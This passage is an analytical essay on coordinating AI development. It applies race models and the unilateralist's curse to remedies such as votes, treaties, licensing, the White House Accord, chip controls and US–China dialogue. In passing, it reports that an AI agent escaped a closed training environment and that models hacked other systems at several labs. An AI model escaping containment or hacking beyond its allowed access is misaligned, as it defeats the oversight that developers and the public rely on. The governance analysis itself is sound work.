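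Developers' speed is no better as evidence than their words, because, as Grace argues, they may hurry even when the incentives do not reward it. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Coxon gave up his job, OpenAI interrupted some of its training, and Anthropic agreed to let evaluators in and to wait 14 days between training a model and using it to improve the next. The companies' sacrifices are small compared with the danger they describe, which suggests that they care about safety but strongly want to avoid falling behind.

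Lobbying also provides evidence of which structure the industry is in. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that would slow down if it could trust its competitors has a strong interest in rules that let outsiders inspect all of them, and could show this by supporting such rules before it knew whether it was ahead. It might still reasonably oppose a state audit that would bind it but not its foreign rivals.

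## Which remedy fits which structure

An outside audit serves a different purpose in each structure. It gives a second opinion to a developer that is optimistic in good faith, and it shows a developer worried that its rivals will break their commitments whether they are keeping them. A developer that wants to win whatever its rivals do will ignore a bad result unless it carries a penalty. The effects of other remedies also depend on the structure, and some that help in one do harm in another.

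### Deferring to the group

To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*. Someone who acts for the common good and could take or block a step alone should become less willing to do so, by enough that the curse would disappear if everyone did the same. There are three ways to do this.

The most direct remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the actors to share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. In the earlier example of five actors and a step worth −1, this cuts the risk that someone takes the step from 57.8% to 1.3%. But the actors have to know who the others are, have time to talk, and reach a joint estimate.

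Without a discussion, each actor can still correct its own estimate, just as a sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth. In the earlier example from Bostrom and colleagues, an actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. With four actors and a step worth −1, this higher threshold cuts the chance that someone takes the step from 49.9% to 8.8%. But it also makes the group more likely to miss a good step. If the step is worth +1, the chance that nobody takes it rises from less than 0.1% to 6.3%. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often make this correction, because few can reason so precisely and the value of a real step is seldom a single number.

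The remaining route is for each actor to keep its own opinion but let the group decide what it does. Even an arbitrary rule would help. If only the tallest of the five could decide, the risk would fall to 15.9%, the figure for a single actor. A majority vote lowers it to 3.1%, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake. That is slightly worse than averaging, but a vote is easier to organise, and one extreme estimate cannot decide the result. An actor that cannot hold a vote can imagine one and go ahead only if it expects most of the others to approve.

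A vote can still go wrong if it includes only those who can act. Suppose nine groups consider building a dangerous system. Four decide it would be a mistake and never buy the chips. The other five later vote 3 to 2 to go ahead, although all nine together would have voted 6 to 3 against. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't resolve it. It would affect a vote among AI companies, since many people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build have never tried to build it.

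### The 1974 moratorium

Biologists did something close to this in 1974. Two years earlier, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford had used a virus that can cause cancer to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. They planned to insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that this might endanger laboratory workers, and Berg put the experiment off. But other researchers continued, and by the summer of 1973 they had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes still worked.

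In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking everyone to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the dangers. According to the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them complied. The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and recommended that the research continue under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued its guidelines in 1976 and could withhold funding from anyone who ignored them.

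The moratorium had no such backing. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that nobody enforced it and its organisers kept it narrow partly so that others would accept it. She also describes a bias that makes the curse worse. Berg and two other prominent scientists observed that people thought their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his worries if the work had been his own. A shared pause avoids this because it doesn't depend on what each scientist thinks of their own experiment.

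AI developers would find such a pause much harder to copy. The moratorium lasted about seven months and applied to every laboratory, so nobody expected to lose much by obeying it. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure are greater. Berg thinks publicly funded scientists should reach an understanding with the public before commercial interests get involved. However, companies later followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although nothing obliged them to. They had money to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply. Commercial interests are therefore not always an obstacle, but they probably are when complying means giving up a company's main product.

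The feared dangers also turned out to be close to nil. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that scientists did millions of experiments over the next twenty years without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium therefore delayed worthwhile research. That was a modest loss given how little anyone knew in 1974, and it stayed modest because the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence improved. A pause that nobody could lift would do much more harm.

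### Has acting alone mostly done good?

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, and that adding another would slow progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery; and Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues give another example, Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most others with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

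Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have favoured the leak. A better answer, from a reader's comment on the forum post, is that many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so they were not neutral judges of the common good. The same is true of slave owners and Nazi officials. The principle of conformity is meant for people who share an aim but disagree about how to achieve it, and it gives nobody a reason to defer to a majority with a different aim.

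Acting alone can also do more good than harm and still be worse than voting. Suppose half of the steps open to five actors are worth +1 and half are worth −1, and the actors' errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. The group gains an average of 0.21 per step if each acts alone, which is better than never acting, but 0.47 if they vote.

Voting becomes better than acting alone when the harmful steps are much larger and harder to judge. If they are worth −10 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, acting alone loses 2.4 per step on average, while voting gains 0.13. A good historical record is therefore a poor guide to technologies whose worst outcomes have no precedent.

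Armstrong makes a similar distinction about business. Innovators pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, and most of those ideas probably are. The curse gives each innovator good reason to doubt their own judgment, but society still benefits from letting them try. That reasoning holds as long as a failure hurts mainly the person who took the risk.

### Making it less rewarding to be first

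A vote will not stop a developer that gains by ignoring the result. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when the teams know nothing about their capabilities, the risk falls if there are fewer teams, less enmity between them, or if capability matters more relative to risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing technology, merging projects, and directing research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

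Sharing the benefits lowers enmity because losing leaves a team less badly off. With five teams and μ = 1, the risk disappears only if the losers get at least 80% of what the winner gets. That is a lot to ask of a winner, and the promise may be hard to enforce. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing among ways to reduce the chance of conflict or dangerous racing, but expects only soft commitments to be technically feasible. A state whose AI gave it a decisive military advantage could break its promise with little fear of the consequences.

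At full enmity, merging five teams into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, and merging them into one ends the race. Merging into one also counters the unilateralist's curse, because the partners make one decision together. If all five decide by majority vote, the risk of error is 3.1% instead of 57.8%.

A single firm achieves much less by dropping out. With μ = 1 and full enmity, going from five racing teams to four lowers the risk only from 80% to 75%. Each remaining team now has a 25% chance of winning instead of 20%, so it has slightly more to lose from a disaster and raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.25.

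Staying in the race but being careful doesn't achieve much either. If four teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and the fifth chooses 0.6, the careful team wins only 1.6% of the time.

Anthropic faced this choice in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and made some commitments conditional on rivals doing the same.

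The Armstrong model supports the claim that one company achieves little by pausing. It doesn't support the idea that the company does much good by continuing, unless the company changes what the others do. Anthropic says it hopes to influence them through its research, example and policy work.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the collective-action problem is real but point out that a pause could also have influenced others. It would have credibly signalled that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, and might have prompted governments to act. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, then by its own logic it must press harder for regulation. They wrote this before Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing in June.

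A rule that binds everyone avoids the weakness of acting alone. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends regulation that holds developers to a common standard and gives an advantage only to companies with better safety, not more money or better lawyers. Suppose a rule made all five teams choose a safety level of 0.8. The risk would fall from 80% to 20%, and each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.04 to 0.16, so all five would have reason to support the rule. But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.5 would raise its expected payoff to 0.25. The rule therefore needs inspectors who are likely to notice cheating and a penalty larger than the gain from it.

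### Strengthening the weakest link

A developer that doubts the others are complying needs a way to check on them, one that cannot comply needs help, and one that is unwilling needs pressure or a better offer.

In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) classify treaty verification as a "better-shot" good, for which the largest contribution matters most. A single country with excellent satellites and inspectors can do much of the work for everyone. They classify enforcement as a "weaker-link" good, for which the smallest contribution matters most. Their example is the smuggling of endangered species or ozone-depleting chemicals, where one country with lax customs officers can undo much of the others' work. Smuggled AI chips would pose the same problem.

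How to verify an AI pause is still partly unsolved. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question how governments could monitor even the computing power they know about to make sure nobody uses it to break a halt.

Helping a developer that cannot comply may also make it a stronger competitor. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety research may advance a rival's capabilities or reveal sensitive information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on government AI safety institutes, argues that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because making a system safer also makes it more reliable.

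A weak competitor may be less likely to deploy unsafe technology if it stays weak. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the lagging state is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Helping it guard against theft is therefore better than giving it general technical help, because security protects everyone without bringing the lagging state much closer to the frontier.

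Pressure has a similar drawback. Cutting a holdout off from chips or customers can slow it down and reduce what it would gain by winning. But if the holdout fears that the winners will treat it worse after they succeed, its enmity rises and it has more reason to take risks. Pressure works best when the holdout knows that the pressure will end if it joins.

The number of potential holdouts also matters. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. If all 72 could build a dangerous system and each were 95% likely to hold back, the chance that all would hold back would be only 2.5%. A workable agreement would therefore have to keep most such programmes from getting the means to build one.

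### When openness speeds up a race

Verification and shared evidence both require developers to reveal information. Evidence about danger can correct an honest mistake, but data about capabilities also show each developer how close its rivals are.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, examine when this is dangerous. They adapt the Armstrong model to two states, and a higher score now makes victory more likely instead of certain. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

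1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)),

where *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, and 73% if *m* is 10.

Openness about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. A state that learns it is far behind may give up and stop cutting corners, but two states that learn they are almost level may both drop their precautions, as in the Armstrong model. With an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, the race is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, as long as *m* is below about 6. Above that, the shared knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

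Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States gave new priority to its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. Secrecy did harm in the competition over long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build more. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

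The missile case is weaker evidence than it looks. The Americans learned in 1961 that they were ahead, yet by 1965 they had more than a thousand missiles. Fear of being behind cannot explain most of that increase, so better information might not have prevented it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures and its results become easier to predict. In 2023 they cited excitement about language models as an example of hype, because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. If the leading companies are right that they may soon automate AI research, the warning about openness between close rivals has become more relevant.

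Rivals who reveal their capabilities before agreeing on anything may discover that the race is close and speed up, but once they have agreed to slow down, the same disclosure reveals cheating and helps the agreement last. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that when agreements are possible, states can make their own restraint depend on what they see the other doing. This matters because hidden progress can destroy cooperation in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

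Developers could also try to share evidence of danger without revealing much about their capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) suggests reporting only when a model passes thresholds set high enough to hide the details. Even such a report can hint at capabilities, because a model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities is often more capable in general. A rival that hears the warning may conclude that it is falling behind.

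Companies could also inform the government but not their competitors. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), based on role-playing games about the development of advanced AI, concludes that compulsory transparency could help even if only officials saw the data. But theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in those games, and an office that held every company's secrets would be a tempting target for thieves. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* also warns that companies may stop volunteering information if officials handle it badly.

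A race also makes the curse harder to correct. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, and that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders proper public debate about the risks. As a result, the developers who most need to compare their risk estimates have the strongest reasons to withhold them.

### Vetoes and holdouts

Some remedies for a weakest link create new problems. According to a passage quoted in the forum discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, if an agreement can't be enforced on everyone, responsible developers may keep to it while irresponsible ones rush ahead.

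The Armstrong model can show how large this effect might be. Suppose four teams bind themselves to complete safety and a fifth stays out, with μ = 1 and full enmity. The holdout does best with a safety level of about 0.61, which lets it win 59% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.36, compared with 0.2 if it joined and 0.04 if all five raced, so the agreement makes staying out very attractive.

Even so, the four are right to go ahead, because the probability of disaster falls from 80% to 23% and each of them gets 0.10 instead of 0.04. An incomplete agreement can be well worth having when only the first system matters, provided its members can hold each other to it.

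It is worth less if a system that comes second can also cause a disaster. At the same safety level, the holdout's system then brings a 39% risk whether or not it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that teams also become less careful when the loser's precautions matter, because each team's care partly benefits its rival. When μ = 1 and the higher score always wins, the risk for two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities rises from 50% to 75% if overall safety is the average of the two teams' levels.

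A treaty can remove the holdout's advantage by taking effect only when all five teams have signed. If the fifth team refuses, the result is a race, which is worth 0.04 to it, whereas signing is worth 0.2. The clause also protects developers that doubt the others. In the example of five research programmes that are worthless unless all of them go ahead, each developer needed to be at least 84% sure that each of the others would go ahead. With the clause, no developer spends anything until all have signed. However, the fifth team may not believe that the other four would race if it refused, since they would do better to go ahead with the treaty on their own.

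The same clause gives each party a veto and so creates the reversed curse. If the treaty is worth +1, there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of the five wrongly refuses, as in the earlier veto example. The chance that mistaken refusals block the treaty falls to 18.1% if it needs only four signatures, and to 3.1% if it needs three. Each reduction makes the treaty easier to start but lets one more developer stay out. A high threshold makes sense if one developer outside the treaty could cause a disaster alone, and a lower one if most of the danger disappears when most developers stop.

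Another way to get every signature is to ask for very little. Arce and Sandler observe that recent environmental treaties tended to record what countries would have done anyway. Most countries that signed the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions, had already met or nearly met the target. Countries in a very different position, such as the United Kingdom, did not sign. An AI treaty that every developer signed without argument might also require only what they would have done anyway.

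### Would one licensing authority solve all three?

Armstrong argues that institutions built for coordination also lessen the curse. Countries negotiate over pollution mainly to decide who should bear the cost, but they have to exchange information and compare estimates of the benefits along the way. The talks continue until all the powerful countries accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the few remaining objectors are too weak to stop it. One institution can therefore help with more than one structure, although Armstrong makes an exception for future AI.

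A licensing authority would go further by requiring developers to get its permission before building any system above a certain level of capability. It would replace the developers' separate judgements with one decision, hold them all to the same standard, and punish any that built without a licence. Anthropic favours something similar, in which third parties would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

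Much would then depend on the authority's own judgement. An official who judged as well as one developer would approve a step worth −1 about 15.9% of the time. A board of five deciding by majority vote would do so 3.1% of the time, but only if its members' errors were independent. Their errors would not be independent if they all relied on the same flawed tests or on evidence the applicant had selected. The board would also reject 3.1% of steps worth +1, whereas at least one of five developers free to act alone would almost always take such a step.

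Licences would not remove the prize either. If the authority licensed only the first developer to meet its standard, it would start a race for the licence. Developers who expected a refusal would also have reason to hide their work, so the authority would still need inspectors and penalties.

The greatest difficulty is that such authorities are national. Bostrom and colleagues note that deferring to national law can recreate the curse between nations, because the country that rates a step most highly is the most likely to allow it. If ten countries each had a five-member board, and all the errors were independent, at least one board would approve a step worth −1 about 27% of the time. Countries might also lower their standards to attract developers, which is why Anthropic wants them to harmonise their rules.

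A single world authority would avoid this, but states would have to create it by treaty, and each could refuse to join. Licensing could therefore address all three structures within a country that can find and inspect its developers, but holdouts and vetoes would return between countries.

The table sets the main remedies against the three structures.

| Remedy | Unilateralist's curse | Race | Weakest link |
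|---|---|---|---|
| Share evidence of danger | Corrects independent errors | Helps if the danger proves to outweigh the prize | Persuades a mistaken holdout, but not one that wants the prize |
| Hold a majority vote | Cuts the risk sharply | Fails unless someone enforces the result | Fails if the holdout ignores the result |
| One developer withdraws | Removes one chance of error | Does little | Does little while others can still build |
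| Merge projects | Leaves fewer separate decisions | Lowers the risk | Works if every capable project joins |
| Share the benefits | Has no direct effect | Lowers enmity | Wins over a holdout that fears losing |
| Reveal capabilities | Does little | Can speed up a close race, but supports pacing under an agreement | Makes verification easier |
| Give technical help | Corrects errors caused by poor tests | May strengthen a rival | Suits a developer that cannot comply alone |
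| Treaty that needs every signature | One mistaken refusal can block it | Removes the reward for staying out | Works if all sign and comply |
| Treaty without the holdout | Leaves the holdout free to make a mistake | Lowers the risk but raises the holdout's prize | Fails if one system is enough for disaster |
| Licensing with inspections and penalties | Replaces many judgements with one | Works if penalties outweigh the prize | Works only where the authority has power |

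## What current governance proposals would fix

By December 2026, AI companies, governments and researchers had proposed many ways to control the most powerful AI systems. The table compares six that differ widely in what they would change. It shows whether each would improve judgement before an irreversible step, shrink the prize for winning a race, reach holdouts, and let others check compliance.

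| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Improves judgement | Shrinks the prize | Reaches holdouts | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed capability limits | Proposed by OpenAI, no terms set | If an outsider judges the safeguards | While the limit holds | Only if they join | Partly |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Somewhat | No | No | Partly, by auditors |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | Replaces developers' judgement | Within the US | Only in the US | With inspectors |
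| Chip rule on remote access | In force | No | No | Yes, by limiting their means | Partly |
| US–China dialogue | Agreed, few details public | Possibly | No | Brings in China | Not by talks alone |
| Threat of sabotage | Strategy paper | No | If the threat is credible | Yes, by force | Only by spying |

### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for both building AI and limiting it so that people stay in control of their future. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so the limits would move. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods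 improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

A shared limit on AI development is a remedy for an assurance game. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious developers fall behind. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. A shared limit would remove much of that disadvantage, because rivals would have to stop at the same point. But Constantin notes that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

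It also matters who decides that the safeguards are good enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested earlier in November that each developer could adopt the common limits individually. If each also judges its own safeguards, the curse remains, because the most optimistic developer will pass the limit first. A single outside judge would reduce that risk even if it were no better than the developers at assessing safeguards.

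A limit could even make the next stage of a race closer, because rivals can catch up while the leader waits. Several developers may then be level when the limit moves. A leader with rivals close behind has more reason to cut its precautions, as in the Armstrong model, so the test of safeguards would have to be strict enough to prevent such cuts.

### What should the limit measure?

OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual next word, and its perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the actual next word a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At one in three, the loss would be 1.10 and the perplexity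 3. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast a model's strength after *pretraining*, the first stage of training. A developer could therefore see in advance that it was approaching a limit.

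But loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

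A developer normally wants its model to do well on a test, but a developer near the limit would want a low score. It could game the test by leaving anything that resembled the test passages out of the training data. Inspectors could keep the passages secret, but they would still have to test the model before reinforcement learning, when normally only its developer has access to it.

One alternative is to limit the inputs to AI research instead of its outputs. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the computing power that companies use to improve their models. They look for a definition of such work that companies could not evade by relabelling it and that experts would apply fairly consistently. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to leave out some safety research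 and product development, so that companies can use their remaining computing power to improve safety. They lean towards counting doubtful cases.

Such a limit would slow AI only to the extent that progress depends on computing power. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods doubled what a developer could get from each chip every year, halving its chips would set it back only a year. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods, and Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

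### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

Even with a good measure, American companies may not be free to agree on a limit. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. The plaintiffs cite the public support that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis gave Amodei on the day his essay appeared, as well as the employees' July statement (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

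The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself. In an assurance game, their position would forbid the promises that would make developers willing to slow down, and leave them only the option of slowing down alone, which they are least willing to do. The plaintiffs' lawyer replies that safety is too important to leave to private agreements between powerful companies that profit from AI. That is a good reason to have an independent body set and check the limits, but it does not show that consumers would be safer if every company had to decide alone.

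According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Amodei had already written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Pachocki's version, in which each developer adopts the limits individually, may be easier to defend in court. But the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements, so companies that make matching promises in public may still be accused of having an agreement.

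Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law can recognize genuine safety cooperation or whether such cooperation needs special protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. A bill from Senators Banks and Schiff, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. This would help developers pool evidence and correct honest errors, but it would not let them agree on a pace of development.

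Mills also reports the charge that Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals. How fair the charge is depends on the rule. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. A capability limit favors smaller companies at first, since it stops the leaders while the others catch up. It would protect the leaders if no one else could afford to prove that their safeguards were good enough to go further.

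### The White House Accord

Six companies have already accepted common commitments. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

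The Accord itself set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a plan for their technical controls by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

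The Accord does most for a developer that tries to be careful but fails. Under the Accord, companies should ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, a requirement that followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Extra checks can catch faults that a company's own staff miss. If the controls, the internal team and the auditor each miss a certain fault 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same flawed test, all three will still miss it 30% of the time.

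An auditor can also correct an optimistic developer, but only about what it audits. Audits under the Accord check whether a company's controls work, and a company with excellent controls might still be building something that nobody should build. The Accord also doesn't reduce the value of being first, so a company could pass every audit and still speed up.

Competition can limit what outsiders learn from an audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative so that it wouldn't help other developers. Rivals and governments therefore have to trust METR's judgement. That may be enough for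 an agreement if everyone accepts the same auditor, since a rival needs to know whether Anthropic is complying, not how its methods work.

The Accord does not bind companies that did not sign it, including every Chinese developer, and only weakly constrains those that did. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The best argument for the Accord is that it brought six competitors under the same commitments without waiting for Congress. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could later become law.

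### A ban by law

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it.

Within the United States, a well-enforced ban would deal with all three structures. An optimistic developer could not act on its own judgement, nobody could openly profit from being first, and a developer willing to stop would have less reason to worry about its American rivals. Antitrust law would also be less of an obstacle, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making an agreement.

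Critics of the bill say it would cover too much. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a 2026 article in the magazine *Reason*, makes this objection in its title. A broad definition is harder to evade, for the reason Westover and Sheffield give, but it also forbids more work that is useful and fairly safe. According to *Reason*, Casar has since made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

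A narrower ban might be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to decide when ordinary use of AI in research had become AI improving itself, and a court would have to agree. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and was looking for signs of such self-improvement, yet much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Neither version would bind other countries, so the value of an American ban depends partly on whether China would follow it. In the earlier example with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the United States loses 180 if both countries build, 260 if only China builds, and nothing if neither does. If China is certain to build without an American ban, the ban is worthwhile for the United States as long as China is more than 31% likely to follow it. At a 5% risk, the threshold is 68%, and China would have little reason to follow because it would gain 50 by building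 alone. People who support a ban and people who fear it would let China win may therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Cutting off computing power

The United States can also slow Chinese developers without their consent. American export controls already restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use these chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the change in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

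The rule could have a large effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in *The Business Times*. Unlike the Accord or an agreed limit, the rule affects even developers that don't want to cooperate. It also prevents developers that cannot get enough chips from building a dangerous system by mistake.

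Whether chip controls make a race safer depends on what the leader does with its larger lead and how the follower reacts. In the Armstrong model, when every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If chip controls increase only the lead, to 0.3, the risk falls to 40%. If they also raise enmity to 0.75, the risk returns to 60%, and at full enmity it is 70%. In this model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

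Chinese leaders could easily read the rule as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind, which would make losing the race look worse to them. Supporters can answer that China was already competing hard before the rule and that a close race is dangerous even between friendly rivals. Both arguments may be right, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

The rule also protects the leading American companies from foreign competitors and gives them more time to be careful, but it doesn't require them to slow down. Over time it may become harder to enforce. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips already handle substantial traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. If Chinese companies move to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, the United States will lose its power to cut them off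 and some of its ability to monitor them, which a later agreement would need.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have also started to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

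These measures would mainly help each country avoid mistakes about the other, and they don't require either to slow down. Regular contact could help prevent errors like Rotblat's about the German bomb. The countries could also share evidence of danger, which might turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game if each knew that the other accepted the evidence.

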